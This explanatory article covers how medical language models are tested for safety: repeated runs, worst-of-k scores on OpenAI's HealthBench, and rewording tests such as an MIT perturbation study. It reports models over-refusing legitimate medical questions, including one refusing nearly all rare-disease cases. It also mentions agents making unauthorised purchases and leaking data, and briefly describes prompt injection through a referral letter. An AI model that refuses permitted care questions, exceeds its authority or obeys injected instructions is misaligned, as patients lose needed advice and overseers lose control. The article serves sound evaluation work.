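# Testing whether medical language models stay safe under varied and adversarial conversations

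## What is tested, and what can vary

Robustness testing of medical language models checks whether a chatbot or decision aid that gives safe advice once still gives it when something changes that should make no difference. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers are trying these models for answering patients, sorting callers by urgency and preparing orders for clinicians. The tests concentrate on safety-critical behaviour, where a failure can directly injure someone. Examples include recognising an emergency, warning of a dangerous drug and responding to a user's suicide risk.

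### The parts of a deployed system

Patients always use a language model as part of a larger product, although people often speak of testing "the model". Most of these medical products use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that one company trains and many others adapt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, noted in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that the maker of the medical product may have little control over later changes to the foundation model.

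When a patient sends a message, the product's software assembles a single text for the model to read. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The software then adds the conversation so far, which it must resend each time because the model by itself keeps nothing between replies. Many products also add retrieved documents, such as passages from a clinical guideline or the patient's record that a search step has selected. The model then writes its reply. Filters, often smaller separate models, may check the request or the reply and block or redirect it. The deployed configuration is the whole product as users meet it: model, system prompt, retrieved documents, filters, settings and interface.

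A change to the filters alone can change the answer a patient reads. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and send them to a less capable model, Opus 5. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. Someone who asked the same question about a lab result before and after the update could therefore have received answers from two different models. This is why the FDA now proposes to evaluate the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

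### Why one correct answer says little about the next

At each step the model scores every candidate for the next piece of text, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one candidate at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring candidates. If a candidate has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). Suppose the odds of "ambulance" over "appointment" are nine to one at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they rise to 81 to one, and at temperature 2 they fall to three to one. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable candidates, and top-p keeps the most probable ones up to a fixed total probability.

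Replies to the same prompt often vary even when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely next word. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference early in a reply can change the rest of it. Some testers cannot set the temperature at all. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss*, a 2026 study of removing patients' identities from clinical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature parameter when called through Amazon's cloud service.

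A single correct answer is weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a system that fails on up to 95% of runs of the same case. Thirty correct answers out of thirty still allow a failure rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 300 runs, all correct, to lower that limit to 1%. This explains the interest in measures such as the worst-of-k score, which is the expected lowest score among k runs of the same case.

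Small models can act differently from one run to the next on the same input. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At temperature 0.7, the larger model placed at least one clinical order on 43 tasks. The set of orders differed between runs on all 43, and on 26 the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. The models had four and eight billion parameters and were compressed to run on a hospital's own hardware, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

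Physicians' judgments vary too, and can vary more than those of models. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models rated preventive measures for two patients under long and short visits. The median standard deviation of their ratings was between 0.40 and 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians. This comparison concerns priorities in preventive care, where reasonable doctors disagree, so it does not justify variation in advice about whether to call an ambulance.

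### Robustness, accuracy, reliability and security

Robustness is how well a system stays safe and correct under changes that should not affect its behaviour. Accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that the system answers correctly. Accuracy can be high while robustness is low if the questions are all written in tidy textbook prose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which draws on nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering fields, treats the dimensions of reliability as independent of capability for much the same reason.

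Reliability over identical runs means giving consistent results when nothing about the test changes. A reliable system can still be wrong. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 chose the level of care for 566 written telephone-triage cases without access to the nurses' guidelines. It chose correctly in 47% of them, and repeated runs showed that its errors were systematic, so asking again would mostly have produced the same mistake. A system's outputs can also vary while its score stays the same. In 22 of the 43 tasks that Bellibatlu and colleagues examined, the benchmark returned the same failing verdict on every run even though the orders differed materially, which a right-or-wrong score cannot show.

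Sources differ on how robustness relates to reliability. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability (consistent, dependable outputs) from robustness (performance that holds up under perturbation or a changed context), whereas *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists robustness as one dimension of reliability.

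Security is a system's resistance to attack. It includes problems unrelated to the quality of advice, such as the theft of patient records. It overlaps with robustness when an attack works through the text the model reads. The main case is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in that text so that the model follows them instead of its developer's. For example, an attacker could hide a line of instructions in a referral letter.

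### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is the input. People misspell, leave things out, use lay words and repeat what someone else told them. A perturbation is a controlled change of this kind, made to see whether the output changes. It must not change the correct answer, and checking this takes work. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) checked reworded cases with several language-inference models, two LLM judges and finally a clinical expert. It found that stability differed greatly between 16 open models, that medical specialisation gave no consistent advantage, and that a model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answer would stay the same.

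The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that rewriting questions in lay language lowered the accuracy of small open models by 1.8 percentage points, while inserting false content lowered it by 6.8 points. For GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, lay wording did not reduce accuracy, but false content reduced it by 8.0 points.

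Runtime conditions are a second source of variation. They include the random draw, its settings, and the version of every component in the deployed configuration. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, the logic that links the steps, and the interface as things that can change after release. A test result applies to the combination of these conditions in place on the test date.

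The conversation itself can also affect the model's answers, because each reply becomes part of the model's next input. An early misreading can affect every later reply, and a chat can gradually shift from giving general information to telling someone what to do.

### Accident and attack

All of this can happen unintentionally, whereas an adversarial input is one that somebody chooses in order to make the system fail. Chang and colleagues also distinguish inputs by intent. They describe a misleading clinical input as one that contains the gaps and contradictions of ordinary practice, and an adversarial input as one designed to exploit a weakness. Not every paper keeps to this distinction. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of medical models, first contrasts robustness with adversarial attacks but then lists adversarial attacks among its robustness tests.

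Accidental variation and deliberate attacks call for different calculations. For accidental variation, a tester wants to know how often a disturbance occurs and how often it leads to harm, so an average is informative. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately and can keep trying. The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the unsafe behaviour sought. Even at a rate of 2%, someone who makes fifty independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

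### One patient, five conversations

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that he has had tight chest pain for half an hour, that it spreads to his left arm, and that he is sweating. A safe answer tells him that this may be a heart attack and that he should call the emergency number now. The same facts can reach the system in other ways.

| What changes | What the system receives | What may change in the answer |
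|---|---|---|
| Spelling | The same message, typed in a hurry: "tihgt pain accross chest, left arm to, swetting" | Very little |
| The speaker | His daughter describes her father's symptoms | It speaks to her, and tells her to make the call and stay with him |
| The timing | Eight exchanges about cholesterol and diet, then the symptoms, in passing, at the ninth turn | It drops the earlier subject |
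| Someone else's opinion | The same facts, plus a friend who insists it is indigestion | It explains that a heart attack can feel like indigestion |
| The user's wishes | The same facts, plus a demand not to be sent to hospital | It acknowledges the reluctance and asks what lies behind it, after the advice |

In all five cases, the reply must recognise a possible heart attack, advise an emergency call now, and not contradict that advice later. Its tone, length, reading level and order of explanation can vary. Comparing replies word for word would count harmless differences as failures, while checking only for the word "ambulance" would pass a reply that mentions one and then suggests waiting until morning.

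The last version is the hardest to judge. A competent adult may refuse to go to hospital, and the system should not pretend otherwise. But his refusal does not change what the symptoms mean, so the recommendation should stay the same. The demand also shows how hard it can be to tell accidental pressure from an attack, since a frightened man may write it sincerely and a tester may write the same sentence to see whether the system gives way.

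If the daughter added that the pain only comes when he presses on one rib, that would be new medical information. The system could reasonably ask more questions or weigh the case differently, so a changed answer would not by itself show a lack of robustness.

### Why refusing everything is no solution

A developer could make a system very stable by having it decline every medical question, but a bare refusal would leave the man with chest pain without the one piece of advice he needs. Over-refusal, declining a legitimate request that the system should have answered, is therefore also a failure. So is sending everyone to hospital, which fills emergency departments with people who could have waited. Triage staff call advising more urgent care than a case requires over-triage. Under-triage, advising less urgent care than the case requires, can send a seriously ill person home. In the test by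 Janiszewski and colleagues, GPT-5.2 over-triaged 44% of the cases.

Over-refusal can be severe in a very capable model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the August update, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. It scored 96.6% on the MedQA questions it did answer. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, but refused another. The tests used Anthropic's programming interface, and the promised switch to another model never appeared in them. The responses to all 1,945 refused questions were labelled as coming from Fable 5.

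Refusals are rare in other tests. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four other models in nine languages and recorded explicit refusals from GPT-5.4 in 0.06% of cases. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused ten of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care. Even so, answers to those requests could matter a good deal. In mental-health support, a refusal can deepen distress or close off a route to care, a danger that *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines with users and professionals.

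Models do not seem to need to refuse harmless requests in order to be safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and matching harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and those that refused more of them were no less likely to carry out the harmful ones. Pairing the two kinds of instruction is a simple way to catch a model that is safe only because it refuses harmless requests too. *OR-Bench* (2024), an early large test of over-refusal, calls refusal "a false binary", and counting refusals does miss replies that decline one part of a request and help with the rest.

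### One message or a whole conversation

A single-turn test consists of one message and one reply. It is easy to repeat, and because the tester changes only one thing, any systematic difference in the replies has a known cause. Four of the five chest-pain versions fit this format. The ninth-turn version needs a multi-turn test, which is a conversation with several exchanges. Testing whether the system keeps giving the same advice after the man rejects it also needs a multi-turn test.

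The patient's side of the conversation can come from a fixed script or a simulated patient. A fixed script keeps every run comparable, but it fails when the system asks a question that the script does not answer. A simulated patient is a language model or actor that plays a patient, which allows the tester to hold a full conversation. The patient's replies then depend on the system's, so two runs soon diverge, and the tester has to judge whole conversations that develop differently.

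Scoring answers by hand is slow, so many studies use a model grader, a language model that scores another system's answers. The three graders in *HealthBench-Psych* ranked 20 models in nearly the same order but differed in severity, with one scoring 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524 and another 0.045 below it. Such differences hardly affect a ranking, but they could determine whether a product clears a fixed pass mark.

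Chang and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2025 and found 33 studies of robustness in medical language models. Nearly all tested single prompts rather than conversations, and only 11 used scenarios that a practising clinician might plausibly bring to the system.

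## Repeated runs of the same case: OpenAI's HealthBench

The simplest robustness test is to send a system the same case several times and look at the worst reply as well as the average. OpenAI used this test in May 2025 when it released HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 health conversations for scoring its own and other companies' models.

### How a reply gets its score

Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The users are patients or health workers, and OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. The conversations are in 49 languages, and each ends with a message for the tested model to answer, according to the news site TechRound. The earlier exchanges are fixed, so HealthBench tests a single reply even after a long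 conversation.

A group of 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote a separate checklist of scoring criteria for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion describes something a reply should contain or avoid. It is worth up to ten points, or carries a penalty if the reply would mislead the user. A model grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

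Suppose the checklist for the man with chest pain gives ten points for telling him to call an ambulance now, six for explaining that this may be a heart attack and four for telling him not to drive. A reply that only tells him to call an ambulance is safe and earns ten of the 20 points, or 0.5. An unsafe reply would get the same score if it explained that this may be a heart attack and told him not to drive, but never told him to call.

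HealthBench Consensus partly addresses this problem by using only 34 criteria, which at least two physicians validated. In its 2025 results for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full set and 88.7% on Consensus. o3, a later model that reasons before it answers, scored 59.8% and 92.8%. GPT-4o's low score on the full set therefore came mostly from omitting things that a particular physician wanted, and much less from failing on behaviour that physicians agreed about. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored zero and o3 scored 31.6%.

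### The worst of k runs

All these figures are averages. The worst-of-k score replaces the average for each case with the lowest score that a tester should expect in *k* runs. Let *S* be the score of one run, which varies from run to run. The chance that a single run scores above some level *s* is P(*S* > *s*). If the runs are independent, the chance that all *k* of them score above *s* is P(*S* > *s*)^*k*. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected lowest score is the area under that curve:

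*W*(*k*) = ∫₀¹ P(*S* > *s*)^*k* d*s*

With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *k* grows, the score falls towards that of the worst reply the system ever gives to that case. The tester then averages *W*(*k*) over all cases.

The tester runs each case a fixed number of times, finds the lowest score in every possible group of *k* runs, and averages those lowest scores. Suppose four runs of one case score 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.6. The lower score is 0.2 in three of the six possible pairs, 0.6 in two and 0.8 in one. The worst-of-2 score is therefore (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.8) / 6, or about 0.43.

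TechRound reports that OpenAI put the same question to its models 16 times in 2025, and that the worst score was up to a third below the average. The best models of the time averaged well above their predecessors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists scores of 0.60 for o3, 0.54 for xAI's Grok 3 and 0.52 for Google's Gemini 2.5. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, cites the drop from average to worst score as a sign of fragility and says models still handle emergencies and missing information unreliably.

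Fairly ordinary variation between runs can produce a fall of a third in the worst-of-16 score. If the scores on a case follow a bell curve, the lowest of 16 lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations below the mean. For a model that averages 0.60, a third is 0.20, so a standard deviation of 0.11 is enough. On the chest-pain checklist that is about two points out of 20, less than the value of the warning not to drive. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* also reports that incomplete replies were the most common weakness in the 2025 results. The worst-of-16 result shows that the quality of advice varied a good deal between runs, but not that one reply in 16 was dangerous. To learn that, a tester would have to compute the worst-of-k score for the critical criterion alone, such as whether the reply told the man to call an ambulance.

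### Two systems with the same average

If a reply can only pass or fail a criterion, and the system passes a case with probability *p*, the system's worst-of-k score on that case is *p*^*k*, the chance of passing *k* times in a row.

Two hypothetical systems both pass 95% of all runs. System A passes each case on 95% of runs, while System B always passes the same 95% of cases and always fails the rest. The table shows the chance that each system passes a randomly chosen case on every run.

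| Runs of the case | System A (erratic) | System B (consistent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 16 | 44% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 95% |

Reporting only the average would hide that A can fail any patient, while B fails the same kinds of patient every time. The two systems also need different fixes. A developer can find B's failures by running each case once, and can reproduce them while working on them. System A fails a different 5% of cases on each run. A product could ask the same question twice and follow the more cautious reply, which would cut A's failures from 5% to 0.25% if the runs are independent, but would not reduce B's.

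B scores far higher than A on worst-of-k, but if every patient asks once, the two systems give the same number of unsafe replies. B is more predictable, but the patients it fails never get a safe answer, however often they ask. A tester therefore needs both the average and the worst-of-k score, and preferably the pass rate for each case.

Real systems fail in both ways. The small models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested resembled A because they placed different orders from one run to the next. GPT-5.2's errors in Janiszewski and colleagues' telephone-triage test were closer to B's.

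### How many runs are enough

After 300 runs without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be about 1%. If a system fails with probability *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% limit is the value of *f* at which this chance drops to 5%. For small *f*, it is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If one run fails, the tester needs about 470 runs in total to reach the same 1% limit, and if two fail, about 630.

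The calculation requires independent runs, and running 30 cases ten times each does not produce 300 independent runs. System B fails the same one case in 20 every time. If a tester draws 30 cases at random, the chance of missing all of B's bad cases is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so B would pass all 300 runs in roughly one test out of five. With 300 different cases, each run once, the chance of missing all the bad cases is about one in five million.

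Most systems probably lie somewhere between A and B. Statisticians describe where with the correlation *r* between runs of the same case, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. If each case is run *m* times, the effective number of runs is the total number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 30 cases run ten times each, this gives 300 effective runs at *r* = 0, about 55 at *r* = 0.5 and 30 at *r* = 1. The corresponding upper limits on the failure rate are about 1%, 5% and 10%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate *r* from the results, so the cautious choice is to count each case only once.

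This suggests spending most of a testing budget on different cases. Repeats are worthwhile for a few cases where any failure would be grave, because repeating a message is the only way to measure how often the system fails on it.

Even 300 different cases are few for a product with many users, since a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 unsafe replies in a million such conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how rare some failures are in ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.02% of replies would break its mental-health rules, compared with 0.03% for GPT-5.5. At 0.02%, a test of 300 random conversations would find no failure about 94% of the time, and it would take about 15,000 clean runs to show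 that the rate was no higher. OpenAI acknowledges that the automatic labels may be imprecise for such rare behaviour, but the method uses messages from real users.

A hospital cannot use HealthBench to estimate how many of its own patients will receive a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the benchmark's conversations for difficulty. A failure rate on difficult cases is still useful for comparing two versions of a product.

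### Later versions and current scores

OpenAI still reports HealthBench scores for new models but now adjusts them for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The score of a 2,000-character reply is unchanged. On the main HealthBench set, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. The following scores come from the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

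| Model | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench, unadjusted | Mean length (characters) | Hard, adjusted | Consensus, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 34.7 | 95.6 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 25.4 | 95.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
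| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest HealthBench score in the table before adjusting for length and the lowest after. The adjusted score hardly changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, a level above which differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality.

The Consensus scores have stayed near 95% since GPT-5. As with systems A and B, the average doesn't show whether the missing points come from the same conversations each time or from different ones. Some of the missing points may also be due to grader mistakes.

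OpenAI recommends measuring further progress with HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026 for tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Scores on this set have risen by 18.5 points since GPT-5. OpenAI says these scores predict improvement on its other internal tests much better than the older scores do.

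OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares models from different companies on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4, which OpenAI later corrected to 64.7. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, Fable 5.1 scored 58.1 and Opus 5 scored 56.4, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used a reply from Opus 5 wherever Fable 5.1 refused a question. The Fable 5.1 score therefore partly reflects Opus 5's replies, though it may be close to what users would see in a product with such a fallback.

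Later that month, OpenAI added MentalHealthBench, a test devoted to mental health. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, and it covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes both HealthBench and MentalHealthBench among its health evaluations.

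### What settings and updates change

The product around the model has the largest measured effect. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version that The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes as built specifically for clinical work. That 11-point difference is nearly as large as the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of the bare model can therefore be badly wrong about the deployed configuration. Here it underestimated performance, but it could overestimate it if, for example, a system prompt limited every reply to two sentences.

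The system prompt alone can have a large effect. The clearest figures in OpenAI's cards concern office work on a computer, where testers counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation reduced the rate of these outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A developer who changes the model therefore has to test the prompt again.

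Many models can also reason with more or less effort before they answer. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at the highest reasoning setting and safety tests at the lowest, because most use is at the lowest. The scores in the GPT-6 Astra announcement are the best achieved at any effort level. A patient who uses a fast, free version may therefore get weaker answers than the published health score suggests. The cards give only one HealthBench score per model, so they do not show how much weaker. The 2025 gap between GPT-4o and o3 is a poor guide to this difference, because those models differ in much more than reasoning.

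Temperature changes how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose a reply depends on one choice between a safe word and an unsafe one, and the model picks the unsafe word 1% of the time at temperature 1. By the temperature formula, it would do so about 0.01% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 9% at temperature 2. But if the model picks the unsafe word 60% of the time at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 69%, and near zero the model would fail almost every time. A low temperature therefore makes an erratic system more like system B, because each failure becomes either very rare or nearly certain.

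Updates can also make a model worse. In OpenAI's difficult simulated conversations about mental health, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's replies complied with company policy, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.5 and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On self-harm, the figure fell from 97.7% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before GPT-6 Astra improved on it. A hospital could notice these releases because they had new names, but smaller changes can happen under the same name. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the scores it published at launch. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations also differs slightly from the one that developers use. A test record should therefore include the exact snapshot and date, and the tester should regularly repeat a fixed set of critical cases, even without an announced change.

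Mistakes in the test setup can also change scores. OpenAI attributes a 1.3-point correction in GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench Professional score to a misconfiguration. That correction is as large as the model's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on the main HealthBench set.

### Can a model grade medical advice?

Physicians could not check 48,562 criteria for every new model, let alone do so 16 times, so OpenAI had to show that GPT-4.1 could grade in their place. It compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on the 34 consensus criteria with those of physicians. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* reports that GPT-4.1 ranked in the top half of the physicians in every theme. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can reliably grade the Consensus score, but weaker evidence that it can grade the full score, which depends mostly on criteria that one physician wrote for one conversation.

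Physicians' judgments may also be an unreliable standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate model replies on mental health with a shared rubric. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean the ratings have almost nothing in common. Disagreement was worst where users were suicidal or in danger of harming themselves, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. If experts differ this much, a grader that matches the average expert may be matching a standard that none of them holds. HealthBench's narrower questions should be easier to agree on, since the grader only decides whether a reply meets a specific criterion. But people still have to choose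 the criteria and their points, and psychiatrists who disagree about what a good reply is would presumably choose differently.

A grader may also favour models from its own company. *HealthBench-Psych* used graders from several vendors, and their rankings agreed closely, which suggests that such favouritism has little effect on the order of models. A bigger problem for anyone who reruns the test is that some graders are stricter than others. The version of *HealthBench* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of AI tests, uses GPT-4o mini as its default grader, whereas OpenAI used GPT-4.1, so its scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's unless the tester changes that setting.

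Repeated runs make grader errors more damaging. If a grader wrongly fails a random 1% of safe replies, the chance of at least one false failure over 16 runs of a case is about 15%, so a perfectly safe system would get a worst-of-16 score of 0.85. OpenAI makes a similar point about its tests with repeated attacks, where both the model and the grader have to perform correctly on every attempt. Physicians can catch these errors by reading just the lowest-scoring reply for each critical case, which takes little work compared with the test itself.

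### A developer testing its own models

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, chose the physicians and the grader, and sells the models that score highest. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI's physician network develops evaluation criteria and also reviews the models' replies and identifies their failures. Even without bad faith, OpenAI's models could come to suit these physicians' preferences, and part of the gain in score would then disappear with a different group of physicians. The conversations are public, so any developer's model may also have been trained on them.

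Physicians' own replies scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, well below GPT-5.4, even though the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. This comparison calls for particular caution because the format may suit a language model better than a physician. Doctors do not normally write chat-style answers, as The Decoder pointed out about the original HealthBench.

On the other hand, OpenAI has published results that are unfavorable to it. It reported the worst-of-16 fall in 2025, and the length adjustment lowered GPT-5.1's score by 13 points. Outsiders can also check its claims against the public data, unlike with a private test. National Law Review's *HealthBench* describes the benchmark as a baseline for regulatory review. The benchmark seems inadequate for that role, because its scores usually describe a model without the product around it, and the independence of graders is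 also a concern in the FDA's proposal.

In its attack tests, OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts, but the health sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards give averages and no worst-of-k scores. This is the main gap in the evidence on repeated runs, because it leaves unclear whether the one-third drop in worst-of-k scores has shrunk since 2025. An outside group could find out by running the full set 16 times, which would take 80,000 replies and roughly 777,000 grader verdicts. Testing only the 34 consensus criteria would take far fewer.

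## Rewording the patient's message without changing the medical facts

A system that gives consistent advice over repeated runs may still change that advice when a patient writes in capitals, misspells words or sounds panicked. Perturbation tests measure how often this happens.

### Separating the effect of rewording from chance

The tester first chooses a change that leaves the right answer intact. The system then answers the original and reworded messages in separate conversations, because seeing its first answer may influence its second. *Same Facts, Different Updates* tested models both with and without their first answer in view, in a task where they allocated medical resources between two people, and found that this difference affected how they reacted to an added sentence. Next, the tester reduces each reply to a decision, such as whether it advises seeing a doctor, and counts the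 cases in which the decision differs. Some decisions change even without rewording, so the tester also runs the original message a second time and subtracts the number of changes between the two runs of the original.

Suppose a system answers the same 200 patient messages twice, and its decision changes in 16 cases, or 8%. When it answers reworded versions, its decision differs from the first run in 30 cases, or 15%. Subtracting the 8% leaves an effect of seven percentage points, or 14 cases, from rewording. A tester who skipped the subtraction would report an effect about twice as large. Nobody can tell which 14 of the 30 changes the rewording caused. With only 200 cases, the margin of error on the effect is about six percentage points either way.

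The subtraction can also hide an effect. Let *p* be the chance that the system advises a visit after the original message, and *q* the chance after the reworded one. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A run of the original and a run of the reworded message disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The difference between the two is

(*p* − *q*)(2*p* − 1)

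Suppose the model gives safe advice with probability *p* on the original message and *q* on the reworded one. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, two runs of the original disagree 18% of the time, and a run of the original disagrees with a run of the reworded message 34% of the time, so the corrected effect is 16 percentage points. But if *p* is 0.5, the corrected effect is zero whatever *q* is. Rewording could then cut the chance of safe advice from 50% to 20% without changing the rate of disagreement. A tester who can run each version several times should therefore also estimate *p* and *q* and compare them directly.

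It also helps to count changes in each direction separately. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.7, changes from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" rise from 9% to 27%, while changes the other way fall from 9% to 7%. Total changes therefore rise by 16 points, less than the 18-point rise in lost visits.

### The MIT experiment

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used this method on four models: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion and eight billion parameters, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion. The researchers took 61 cancer patients' questions, with summaries of the patients' records, from a set generated by GPT-4, and added 147 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. These total 208 cases, although the paper's text gives 225. The researchers had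 first removed cases involving conditions that affect only one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. Each model answered every version three times at temperature 0.7.

The small Llama model wrote four of the nine perturbations, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "kind of"), or added colourful language ("good heavens", "really"). Simple rules produced the other five, which turned full stops into exclamation marks, made the text all lowercase or all capitals, put random typing errors at 3% of positions, or inserted extra spaces and line breaks at 1.5%. The small Llama model then answered three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource.

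The table gives the changes in percentage points, after subtracting the changes between identical runs and averaging over models and both sets of cases.

| Change to the message | Self-care advice changed | Changed towards self-care | Visit advice changed | Visit no longer advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
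| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

All of these are statistically significant except the one-point shift towards self-care after typing errors. The total number of changes can hide a shift in their direction. With extra spaces, the total for visit advice hardly rose, but lost visits rose by four points, so changes towards more care must have become rarer.

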